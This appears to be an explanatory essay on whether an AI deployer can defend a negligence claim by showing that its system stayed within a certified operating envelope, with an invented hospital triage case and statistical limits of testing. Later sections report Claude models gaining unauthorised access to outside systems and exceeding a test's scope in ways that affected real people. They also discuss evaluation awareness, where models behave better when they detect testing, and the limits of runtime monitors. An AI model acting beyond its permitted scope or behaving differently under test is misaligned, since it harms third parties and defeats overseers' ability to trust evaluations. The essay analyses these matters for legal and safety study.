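# Conformity with a certified operating envelope as a defence for AI deployers

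## What the defence claims, and the terms it uses

Conformity with a certified operating envelope is a defence that an organisation can raise when someone injured by an AI system it uses sues for compensation. The organisation points out that testers approved the system for a stated set of conditions, shows that the system was working within those conditions when the harm occurred, and asks the court to release it from liability or reduce what it owes. Manufacturers of medicines, cars and aircraft have made similar arguments for decades, with mixed success. The AI version is unusual because the organisation raising it is often a hospital, bank or employer that bought the system and had no part in building it.

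### From flight envelopes to AI systems

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. Engineers plot an aircraft's flight envelope as a closed curve on a graph of airspeed against load factor (roughly, how many times the aircraft's own weight the wings are carrying). The US airworthiness rules for large airliners, published online in the government's eCFR, require the structure to be strong enough at every combination of speed and load "on and within the boundaries" of that curve, which must extend to at least 2.5 times the aircraft's weight. Engineers also use the curve in setting the structural operating limits, so it governs both the aircraft's design and its use.

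The manufacturer has to show that the aeroplane holds together inside the envelope, and whoever flies it has to stay inside. The eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft without complying with the limits in its approved manual. It makes an exception for a helicopter using a heliport built over water, which may pass momentarily through a prohibited combination of height and speed if it has floats or an equivalent and could ditch safely. Leaving an envelope can therefore be lawful if the departure was considered beforehand.

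An AI system's operating envelope specifies its permitted inputs, users and settings, what it may do on its own, and how often it may be wrong. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, reduce it to two parameters. A public authority first fixes δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of inputs over which the system has to achieve that rate. Testers then estimate an upper bound on the failure rate within ε, and the system is certified only if that bound is no higher than δ. The guarantee is "explicitly conditional on the operational envelope", so the certificate doesn't cover inputs outside ε. In aviation, the equivalent of δ for a critical function such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl say that no major jurisdiction has yet settled acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

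For now, therefore, a real system's envelope is mostly what its provider wrote down. The EU's AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose". The European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, *Article 3*, explains it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions given in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

A certificate is a statement that the system meets specified requirements inside its envelope. A public authority, an outside assessor or the provider itself may issue it, and a court has good reason not to treat all of these alike. The provider is whoever develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses it under its own authority in professional work.

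### An invented hospital

In an invented case, a hospital runs a system that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists read the urgent ones first. Its certificate covers adults X-rayed on three named scanner models, and allows the system to miss at most 2% of collapsed lungs. Four patients sue because the system wrongly passed their X-rays as normal and they were harmed by the delay before a radiologist read them.

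| Patient | What happened | Inside the envelope? |
|---|---|---|
| A | An adult whose collapsed lung the system missed while keeping to every limit, the 2% included | Yes |
| B | A 15-year-old whose collapsed lung the system missed | No |
| C | An adult missed after a change to the scanner's software, on which the envelope contains nothing | Open to argument |
| D | An adult missed after the provider updated the triage system itself | Open to argument |

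The defence seems well suited to Patient A's claim. If the hospital sees 400 collapsed lungs a year, the certificate allows eight misses, and A is one of the eight. This is residual risk, the harm that somebody has accepted and that remains when everything works as specified. Levy and Perl compare the choice of δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will happen below it. But this comparison gives the hospital only limited help, because a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be liable for careless driving, and a society can accept a rate of harm without having decided that the people harmed should bear the cost.

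B's case is easier to classify. Because it falls outside the envelope, the hospital loses this defence, but it could still win the case. B still has to prove whatever the law requires of a claimant, and the hospital can reply that the system would have missed the same collapse in an adult, or that rough sorting was better than none on a night with no radiologist free. B might also try to hold the provider liable. The AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use contrary to the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, and it is easy to foresee that a tall 15-year-old might end up in an adult queue.

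### Fault, defect and proof

What the patients must prove depends on the kind of claim. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists the usual requirements as a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm. English law has no special regime for AI. In July 2026 an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos published a non-binding legal statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the panel expects contracts to allocate most of the risk, with negligence as the main framework where no contract does. A patient seldom has a contract with the company that built the triage system.

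English courts use the Bolam test to decide whether a doctor took reasonable care. Under this test, professionals are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. The test still applies when the doctor uses AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which considers the panel's statement as it relates to clinical negligence.

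Under strict liability, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone must pay however careful it was, so the dispute is about the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. US courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its own design, from design defects, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, and treat inadequate warnings as a further kind. The test in EU law is whether the product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the US approach, patient A would seem to have no manufacturing defect to complain of, because the system performed to specification. A would have to attack the design, which in practice means attacking the 2%. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts should class inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would give A another route, since a certificate about error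 rates does little to answer a complaint about what the provider left out of the data.

In England, all four patients probably cannot claim in strict liability. Mills & Reeve report the panel's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective tangible products, and that pure software, or AI supplied as a service, will usually fall outside it.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is too thin to decide. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not. The claimant must normally prove carelessness, defect and causation, and the defendant must prove any defence. If the hospital kept no record of which scanner took A's X-ray, the missing record counts against the hospital where conformity is a defence, but against A where the law makes A prove that the system was outside its limits.

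### Two things to show

A hospital that relies on its certificate makes two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that the envelope was sound, meaning that its limits were the right ones and testers had good grounds for believing the system safe enough within them. The second is conformity in use, meaning that the system and the hospital were within those limits when the harm occurred.

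On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed shortly after take-off from New York, killing all 260 people aboard and five on the ground. The first officer had pushed the rudder pedals fully from side to side, making five alternating inputs, and the tail fin broke off. Investigators found that many airline pilots wrongly believed that below a certain speed, called the design manoeuvring speed, they could move the controls however they liked without damaging the structure. *Maneuvering Speed Limitation Statement* (2010), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that the design rules did not cover repeated inputs in one axis at any speed. The FAA responded by changing the wording that flight manuals must carry.

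That corrected what pilots read, but the design standard still tested the fin against a single full rudder input until the FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022) required certain new designs to survive a full input followed by three full reversals. Incidents in 1991 and 1997 had given warning well before the crash. In both, rudder reversals loaded the fin beyond the strength the standard required, and the aircraft survived only because their makers had built the fins stronger than they had to. For about two decades after the accident, the envelope had a known gap that allowed a pilot to respect every printed speed and still break the aeroplane.

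Patient C is in a similar position. The hospital can argue that it used a named scanner model and breached no limit. C can answer that the new scanner software altered the images, so they no longer resembled the test images. The outcome depends largely on how the drafters described the envelope. If they listed scanner models, the hospital was inside it, and C's real complaint is that the list poorly described what the system could handle. If they described properties of the image, as Levy and Perl's ε does, someone can measure whether C's X-ray was within range, and the hospital may have been outside the envelope without knowing it. On Levy and Perl's account, a material shift in real conditions invalidates the certified rate even if nobody has noticed it.

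In D, it is unclear whether the certificate still describes the system. Levy and Perl would require a fresh test, against the same δ and ε, after every material update. The AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" is narrower because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its original assessment. So after an update that D's hospital may have had no power to refuse, its certificate might have lapsed under Levy and Perl's approach but still be valid under the Act's.

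### How much the showing is worth

Suppose the hospital proves both points against patient A, but its own radiologists had complained for months before A's injury that the system was missing small collapses. The law could give the hospital's proof any of four strengths, and each would lead to a quite different trial.

In the weakest version of the defence, conformity is evidence. The judge or jury weighs the certificate against the complaints and may well decide that a careful hospital would have acted on them.

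A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the court must draw unless the other side proves the contrary. The court would have to presume that the hospital took reasonable care unless A proved otherwise, perhaps with the complaints. This adds less than it might seem to, because a claimant in negligence already has to prove carelessness. The presumption mainly prevents the court from disregarding the certificate, unless the statute also requires unusually strong proof to rebut it. It does much more where the law would otherwise put the burden of proof on the defendant.

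Under a complete defence, A loses once the hospital proves that the conditions of the defence are met, even if A can show carelessness of a kind the envelope did not address. The outcome then depends on how the legislature wrote those conditions, for instance on whether a defendant who knew of a problem can still rely on the certificate.

The strongest effect is a bar on the claim itself. The main American example is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including state-law claims for damages. A recovers nothing whether the claim is barred or defeated by a complete defence. But a judge can often dismiss a barred claim at the outset, before the hospital has to hand over its records, so A may never learn how many collapsed lungs the system missed.

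The strength of the defence also affects how far a court can examine the envelope. When conformity is only evidence, A can argue that 2% was too high or that the tests were poor. Under a complete defence or a bar, the approval usually settles both points, and the only question left, if any, is whether the system stayed inside the envelope.

### Why a deployer is not a provider

The best argument for giving the hospital some protection is that it did not choose the training data or the 2%, and probably could not have checked either. Levy and Perl want certification partly because it moves accountability towards the developer, where outsiders can verify it, and away from operators who lack the technical means to assess what they are overseeing. The English panel takes a similar view of highly autonomous systems. According to Pinsent Masons, the panel thinks that the more a system can do without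 human input, the more likely a court is to hold the developer liable for harm it causes in that mode.

But the hospital chose to use the system on these patients. It connected the scanners and set the staffing, and it could have asked a radiologist to recheck the scans the system passed as normal. Herbosch contrasts a driver who chooses to use an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who is unaware that AI is involved. The driver can at least weigh the risk, while the patient depends entirely on the hospital's decisions. English law is already strict about this relationship. Clyde & Co expect NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, to owe patients a non-delegable duty when they use AI. A trust would not discharge that duty merely by handing the task to a careful supplier. They also stress that clinicians must understand the technology and apply their own judgement.

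The investigators of Flight 587 named both the design of the Airbus rudder system and elements of the airline's pilot training as contributing factors. Lawmakers who write about AI also tend to separate the developer's role from the deployer's. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a bill from Senator Durbin, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and the AI Act gives deployers duties of their own.

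This separation matters in court because the hospital holds the evidence about conformity in use, such as patient ages, scanner records and software versions, while the provider holds most of the evidence about whether the envelope was sound. A deployer that raises the defence relies on tests it did not run. If A's lawyers challenge those tests, the hospital may be unable to defend them without the provider's help.

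It is also not always clear who the deployer is. Under the AI Act, an organisation that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the words "have an AI system developed" need careful analysis when an organisation outsources the work, because it is unclear how much control makes the customer a provider. A hospital that commissioned a triage tool from a contractor could therefore count as a provider and lose its best argument, that someone else designed the system.

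## What testing within an envelope proves

The hospital's certificate is based on tests of the triage system on a limited number of X-rays, from which the testers inferred how often the system would fail on all the others. The defence can be no better than that inference. Levy and Perl describe their inference in enough detail for a reader to check each step.

### Two parameters and a test

Levy and Perl split certification into two stages so that nobody can present a value judgement as engineering. In Stage One, the public authority sets and publishes δ and ε before testing starts. They insist that δ cannot come from the developer, the training data or observation of the system, because it expresses how much failure society will accept. ε is more technical, and regulators and developers have to work out together what variation to expect in real use, such as sensor noise or differently worded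 requests.

In Stage Two the developer samples the system's behaviour within the envelope ε to check whether the upper bound on its failure rate is at most δ. Testers need only run the system and record its outputs, so an outside assessor could repeat the test on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

Levy and Perl's example is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. They take aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise in the sensor. Each condition's failure rate is weighted by how often the car meets that condition, and the total must stay within the limit, δ. A regulator could see from this which condition contributed most to the total. But they give no measured failure rate for any of the conditions, so the example explains the procedure without showing that a braking system could pass it.

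### What the tools measure

Stage Two relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Levy and Katz (2021) designed RoMA for image classifiers, which give every possible label a score and choose the highest. RoMA takes one picture and makes many slightly altered copies, in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. For each copy, it records the highest score the network gives any wrong label, and counts the copy as a failure if that score passes a threshold. Wrong answers below the threshold don't count, on the theory that a safety-critical system would warn its operator when the score was so low.

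Failures are usually too rare to count directly, so RoMA extrapolates. If the recorded scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), their average and spread determine how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold. In Levy and Katz's worked example, 10,000 altered copies of one picture produced wrong-label scores averaging 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold was 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Roughly 4% of the curve lies beyond that point, which gave the picture a robustness score of 95.91%.

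gRoMA extends this from one picture to a whole category. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, drew 100 pictures from each of ten categories, ran RoMA around each picture that the network had classified correctly, and averaged the scores. The categories scored between 99.52% and 99.91%, with an error margin of five percentage points.

The words "classified correctly" matter for a defence because they exclude inputs that the system gets wrong from the start. The same network was 93.7% accurate in ordinary testing, so it got about six pictures in 100 wrong, yet every category scored above 99.5% with gRoMA. Both results can be right, because gRoMA measures only how rarely a small disturbance changes a correct answer. Levy and Perl's Stage Two also samples only correctly classified images. If the triage system misses patient A's collapsed lung on a perfectly clean X-ray, this procedure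 never counts the miss. At δ = 2%, it could certify a system that misses far more than 2% of collapsed lungs.

The result also depends on who chooses the pictures. Levy and colleagues filled the airplane category with photographs of one airliner, the Airbus A320-200, and expected a high score because it also appears in the training data. Airplanes did score highest. They acknowledge that the samples must be representative and that choosing them usually takes an expert in the field. The five-point margin is also less certain than it appears. They put the chance of a larger error below 0.16% in every category, but they used the 100 scores themselves to estimate how widely such scores could vary. If the calculation instead assumes that scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as they can in principle, the same formula allows a chance of up to 61% that the average is more than five points too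 high.

The symbol δ has three different meanings, which matters when comparing certificates. In RoMA, δ is the score that a wrong label must reach to count as a failure. In gRoMA, it is the largest change in score that the tester will tolerate, 0.07 in the experiment. Only Levy and Perl's Stage One uses it for the failure rate that the public accepts. None of the tools covers deliberate attack, so a certificate would not help a hospital if somebody had doctored the images.

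### When the scores are not normal

RoMA's extrapolation is valid only if the scores follow a bell curve. RoMA checks this with the Anderson-Darling test, a standard test of fit that gives extra weight to the ends of the curve. In Levy and Katz's experiments, the scores for fewer than 13% of 10,000 pictures passed at the first attempt. When scores fail, RoMA applies the Box-Cox transformation, a power function chosen to make their distribution more bell-shaped, and tests them again. If they fail a second time, it returns no result. Even with the transformation, RoMA completed only 82% of queries in one experiment and 90.48% in another.

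So a tenth or more of the pictures may have no score, and a court can learn nothing about them from an average over the rest. Levy and Perl suggest that testers either try every possible variation and count the failures, which is feasible only when there are few variations, or narrow ε to a region where the scores are normal and mark everything else as uncertified.

Narrowing ε is the practical choice, but the method's limits then determine what the certificate covers. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, used to classify sentences as favourable or unfavourable. When they replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores were normally distributed for 81.60% of 1,821 sentences on one version and 75.07% on the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed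 even after the transformation. In such a case, Levy and Perl suggest switching from typing errors to synonyms. If a system for sorting referral letters were certified this way, the hospital using it would hold a certificate that covered synonyms but not the typing errors its doctors make.

RoMA's estimates for typing errors were still good. On one version, it estimated robustness at 94.44%, compared with 94.61% from an exhaustive count. Failing the normality test removes the guarantee, but an estimate can be accurate without it.

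Comparison with exact counting also gave fairly encouraging results, with RoMA never more than one percentage point out on six small artificial networks. Levy and Perl take this as confirmation that the method can serve mission-critical uses, but those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.35% of inputs, which no hospital would accept. An error of one point would be half the hospital's 2% limit and ten million times the aviation limit. The exact count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five aircraft collision-avoidance networks also tested, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

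Estimates of very small failure rates depend almost entirely on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, the probability of a more extreme score falls to one in a billion about six standard deviations from the average. The most extreme of 1,000 samples will typically be only a little over three standard deviations out, so the estimate beyond that point rests on the assumed shape of the curve.

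### How many cases it takes

Testers can check the hospital's 2% figure without any of these methods by collecting X-rays on which radiologists have confirmed a collapsed lung, running the system on them and counting the misses.

Suppose that a system's true miss rate is 2%. Its chance of catching n independent cases in a row is 0.98 to the power n, which falls below 0.05 when n reaches 149. If a system catches all 149 cases in a test, the testers can therefore report with 95% confidence that it misses at most 2%. This means that a system that misses 2% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular system misses at most 2%.

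A single miss raises the requirement to 236 cases. Good systems also fail often, since one that misses 1%, half the permitted rate, catches 149 in a row only 22% of the time. The provider of such a system has an honest reason to try again with new X-rays, but repeated attempts invalidate the guarantee. A system that misses exactly 2% has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Patient A's lawyers should therefore ask how many times the provider ran the test, as well as the result of the published run.

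They should also ask which cases the test included. If only 15 of the 149 were small collapses and the system caught them all, the miss rate for small collapses could still be as high as 18% at the same confidence. That matters if the hospital's radiologists had been complaining about those cases. Levy and Katz found similar unevenness in their image classifier, where a small disturbance was more than four times as likely to cause an error on a cat as on a truck. A provider that wants to claim a miss rate below 2% on each of the three named scanners needs 149 confirmed cases from each.

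A lot of harm can occur even when the certificate is accurate. A larger hospital that sees 1,000 collapsed lungs a year can miss 20 of them annually and stay within the envelope.

Levy and Perl use a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one, whatever the shape of the distribution. To keep the error within a margin t, with a chance α of being wrong, testers need n ≥ ln(1/α)/(2t²) cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. Levy and Perl mention that a developer could use the formula to work out the sample for one failure in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the answer, which is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ cases.

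| What testers want to show | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed under Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at most 2%, 95% confidence | 149 | 3,745 |
| Failure rate at most one in a billion, 99% confidence | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At a million images a second, the last of these would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are conservative and could force a developer to abandon a system that is safe enough. The failure-free count would take less than an hour and a half at that speed, but somebody would first have to find 4.6 billion representative images and establish the right answer for each. The units also differ, because the aviation limit is per hour of operation and the test yields a rate per image. A braking camera takes thousands of images an hour.

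Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on United States roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that autonomous cars did no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A fleet of 2,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under eight months, but a fleet of that size is usually already carrying the public, so the developer would get the evidence only after release.

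### The certificate as a legal benchmark

In their section "Certified Risk as a Defense Standard", Levy and Perl claim only that a certified failure rate "may also constitute a legally cognizable benchmark" once authorities have set thresholds, comparable to the accepted risks of aircraft and medicines. They leave the consequences for liability to other work. They also require that the authority has arrived at δ publicly and by a process it can defend to the people affected, so a provider that picks its own δ does not meet their condition.

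They think the certificate would make good evidence because it is falsifiable, and that a re-test against the same δ and ε "either confirms or defeats the original certificate". But a re-test can also be inconclusive. Suppose A's lawyers commission a repeat of the 149-case test. If the system catches every case, the certificate stands. To show at the usual 5% significance level that the true miss rate exceeds 2%, they would need at least seven misses. With one to six misses, the outcome would depend on which side had to prove the rate. Even a system with a true miss rate of 1%, within the 2% limit, would miss at least one case 78% of the time.

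### Four kinds of harm inside the envelope

Patient A's missed lung could have any of four explanations, and they don't support the hospital's defence equally well.

A failure within the envelope may be accepted residual risk, where the true failure rate is 2% or lower and the certificate is accurate. The defence fits this case best.

Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can overlook a narrow but catastrophic weakness and so lead to the certification of an unsafe system. Even a large sample can miss a problem if it is drawn from the wrong place. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, concerns four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done. The fourth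 was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the search had left out, so examining the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as severe.

Conditions may have changed since the test, as patient C argues about the scanner software. They can also differ from their description on the day of the test. In those four incidents, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one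 of them fails. Under that rule, the hospital could lose its certificate even if no one had made a mistake, and whether it would know depends on its monitoring.

Finally, the harm may come from a hazard that nobody listed, as with the rudder reversals on Flight 587. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a recent AI example. The UK's AI Security Institute gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a common security exercise, retrieving protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. A failure rate based on whether the model found the data would not have counted these actions.

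One patient's injury seldom shows which explanation is right. Counting misses over a year gives better evidence, but the count still varies by chance. With 1,000 collapsed lungs a year and a true miss rate of exactly 2%, the hospital would see between 12 and 29 misses in about 19 years out of 20. So 28 misses in a year would not prove that the certificate was wrong, though 40 would be very hard to explain by chance.

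### Tests of general-purpose models and agents

The triage system does one thing, but many deployers now use general-purpose models, often as agents that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well tests predict these models' behaviour is not reassuring.

Levy and Perl cite *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), by Stanovsky, Keydar, Perl and colleagues, which reported that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor changes in syntax. A test that used only one phrasing would be a poor basis for a 2% limit on requests in any phrasing.

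The nine runs are about 21% of the 43, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the Institute could only have concluded that the rate was below 6.7% at 95% confidence. The figure also does not carry over to a customer's use, because the Institute had deliberately enabled internet access and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Behaviour under those conditions may well be worse than in ordinary deployment, and nobody can infer the ordinary rate from the test.

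Testers can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to find an upper limit to the model's abilities using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. That judgement may be sound, but it is not a bound in Levy and Perl's sense.

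A more awkward problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, explains that a model may present itself as more honest or cooperative than it would be in use, particularly if it infers that it must appear safe to be released. Sampling theory assumes that the tested cases resemble later ones, so if the model behaves differently under test, a larger sample only measures the wrong behaviour more precisely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

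METR staff reviewed part of that report in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that little harm is to be expected from known misalignment, meaning its models' known tendencies to act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not repeat its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A court would learn less about a failure rate from such a review than from a fresh sample.

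Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but still found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If two well-informed organisations can differ over which side of a threshold a model is on, a deployer will struggle to prove to a court that its system was on the safe side.

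Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on the tests. These reviews concern catastrophic risks, whereas a typical lawsuit against a deployer will be about a smaller failure, such as a wrong payment or a leaked file. Smaller failures are more frequent and easier to count, but evaluation awareness could distort those counts too, whenever the model can tell a test from a real customer.

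### Why a classifier is easier to bound

The triage system looks at one kind of image and gives one of two answers, and a radiologist can later establish whether the answer was right. Its testers can draw X-rays at random from the archives of hospitals like the one that will use it. The network's answer on one X-ray doesn't alter the next patient's X-ray, so the cases are close to independent, and the calculation with 149 cases holds as long as the patients and scanners stay much the same. A simple classifier also has no plans that could lead it to behave better in testing than in use.

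An agent breaks most of those assumptions. Each action changes what it sees next, so testing steps separately gives little evidence about how it will perform on a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that errs on one step in 1,000 will make at least one error in roughly 10% of 100-step tasks. The errors may not be independent, because one early mistake can cause several more. Testing whole tasks avoids this problem, but 149 clean runs at booking travel are no evidence about paying invoices. Somebody also has to decide for each run whether the agent did anything wrong, including things nobody thought to forbid.

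A deployer can narrow the gap by limiting what the agent is able to do. If a bank lets an agent draft letters but technically blocks it from making payments, the bank does not need to estimate how often the agent would pay the wrong person. It needs evidence that the block works, which is much easier to test. It can also write the permitted actions into the envelope, so that the hard statistical question concerns only the letters. The error rate of the underlying general-purpose model may be impossible to bound, but the bank could still have a defensible figure for drafting letters.

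## Proving that the system stayed inside the envelope

A lawsuit concerns one use of a system, and a certificate for the system in general doesn't show what happened in that use. Even if the tests of the triage system were excellent, the hospital still has to show what happened to one patient's X-ray on one day, perhaps two years ago, when the hospital was running software that the provider has since replaced.

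### What the deployer has to reconstruct

| Fact at the time of harm | Usual evidence | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | Version label stored with each result | Provider, sometimes the hospital |
| Input | The original image file | Hospital |
| Setting | Scanner model, scanner software, alarm thresholds | Hospital |
| User | Login records | Hospital |
| Permissions | Access settings in force that day | Hospital or provider |
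| Human supervision | Staff rota, times at which radiologists opened images | Hospital |
| Warnings and overrides | Alert log | Hospital or provider |

Most of the evidence comes from event logs, the time-stamped records that software writes as it works. The AI Act imposes logging duties for high-risk systems, but engineers often design logs to find faults, and these logs can leave out what a court needs. For example, a log might record that the system returned "normal" at 14:03 but not which version produced that answer.

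Patient B, the 15-year-old, should be the easiest case because the image file normally includes a date of birth. Software can use that date to refuse to run on anyone under 18, and if nobody switched that check on, the date proves the breach. However, if B arrived unconscious and the reception desk entered a placeholder, such as 1 January 1900, every log will list B as an adult. The defence should still fail, because the envelope covers only patients who are actually adults. The record would help the hospital only with the separate question of whether it had been careless.

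### Monitors and version records

C's recorded age and scanner model are both within limits, but the scanner had new software. The hospital would need a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input as it arrives and flags any that look unlike the tested ones. For X-rays, the monitor might measure contrast and noise.

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of images outside the envelope and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and 500 are outside the envelope, the monitor flags 475 of those and 2,475 that are inside it. About 84% of its alarms are false, and staff will soon start dismissing them. The absence of a flag seems more useful as evidence, because only 25 of the 47,050 unflagged images are outside the envelope.

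C's lawyers can rightly reply that the 95% is an average over the kinds of change that the monitor's designers tried. If the new scanner software alters images in a way they never tried, the monitor may flag almost none of them. This risk is greatest when the designers built the monitor from the triage system's own training images or internal signals, because the monitor will probably miss the same features that the system misses. A much cruder check, whether the scanner's software has changed since certification, would have caught C's case.

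A count of misses since the scanner update would help too. With a 2% miss rate, we would expect four misses among 200 collapsed lungs, and nine or more would happen by chance only about one time in 50. Even nine wouldn't prove that the update caused C's miss.

In D's case the provider updated the triage system, and the hospital needs to know which version read D's X-ray. When the software runs on the provider's servers, the hospital may have only a version label, which can stay the same while the system changes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an announcement by Anthropic about its model Fable 5. To stop customers using the model to develop competing ones, Anthropic planned to limit its effectiveness by methods such as modifying prompts, and these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so few deployers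 would be affected. But an affected deployer's records would show the correct version and omit the safeguard.

Replaying the case gives the best evidence for D. If the provider kept the certified version, somebody can run D's stored X-ray through both that version and the updated one. If only the certified version flags the collapse, the update made the difference. If both miss it, the hospital may have left the envelope without harming D by doing so. This works for a classifier that gives the same answer every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a replay would give a range of answers, and the parties would have to argue about how often each one appears.

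A language model also has more parts to record, because its standing instructions and connected tools affect what it does as much as its version does. Levy and Perl's point about small changes of wording applies to the deployer's own edits. If the bank with the letter-drafting agent rewrites the agent's instructions, from then on it is running a configuration the testers did not test. A usable record would store the whole configuration each time any part of it changed.

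### A certificate that software can read

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a more formal kind of record, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS). It scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well its behaviour fits human goals and rules), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. If every score reaches the threshold for that country and field, the deployer gets a digitally signed certificate that other software can query. The certificate contains the permitted scope, any conditions, an expiry date, the revocation status and a hash (a short code that changes if the file is edited) of the evidence file.

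Saparning claims that this gives a deployer "non-repudiable proof of due diligence and compliance". But querying the certificate before each X-ray would let a hospital prove only that authorisation was in force at 14:03, for a stated scope, and that nobody had altered the evidence file since the signing. B's X-ray would pass that query just as A's would, because the certificate records what the assessors approved, not what went through the system.

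The hash doesn't make the evidence true either. Saparning says that a mismatch would expose a fake audit, but an audit that was false when the auditor filed it would still match its own hash. The certificate is also meant to lapse automatically when performance drifts below a threshold, but that can happen only if somebody measures the drift. A hospital whose radiologists had complained for months about small collapses would still hold a valid certificate until one of them reported it to whoever could revoke it. Whether the hospital exercised due diligence depends on how it behaved during those months.

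Other parts of the proposal also look unfinished. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but approval requires every score to be at or above its threshold. Read literally, this rule favours dangerous systems, though a high score is presumably meant to indicate low risk. Saparning reports no trial of the scheme.

ADAS expresses conditions, such as a mandatory human veto, in a form that software can check, which would help in court. If the triage system refused to run unless the patient's age, the scanner and the software version all matched the certificate, each accepted X-ray would produce some evidence that the system had stayed inside the envelope.

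A deployer can prove conformity from its logs only when software can test the limit. Software can't test for "appropriate supervision". A hospital's log may show that a radiologist opened an image for four seconds, but the two sides will then bring experts to dispute whether four seconds is appropriate. Conformity with "a radiologist opens every X-ray marked normal within 24 hours" is far easier to prove, though the rule is less subtle. A provider may prefer the vague version, because after an accident it can nearly always say that the supervision was not appropriate.

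### Agents and permitted actions

An agent's envelope consists largely of the actions it may take. These should be easier to check than the contrast of an X-ray, because software can log each tool call and compare it with a list of permitted actions.

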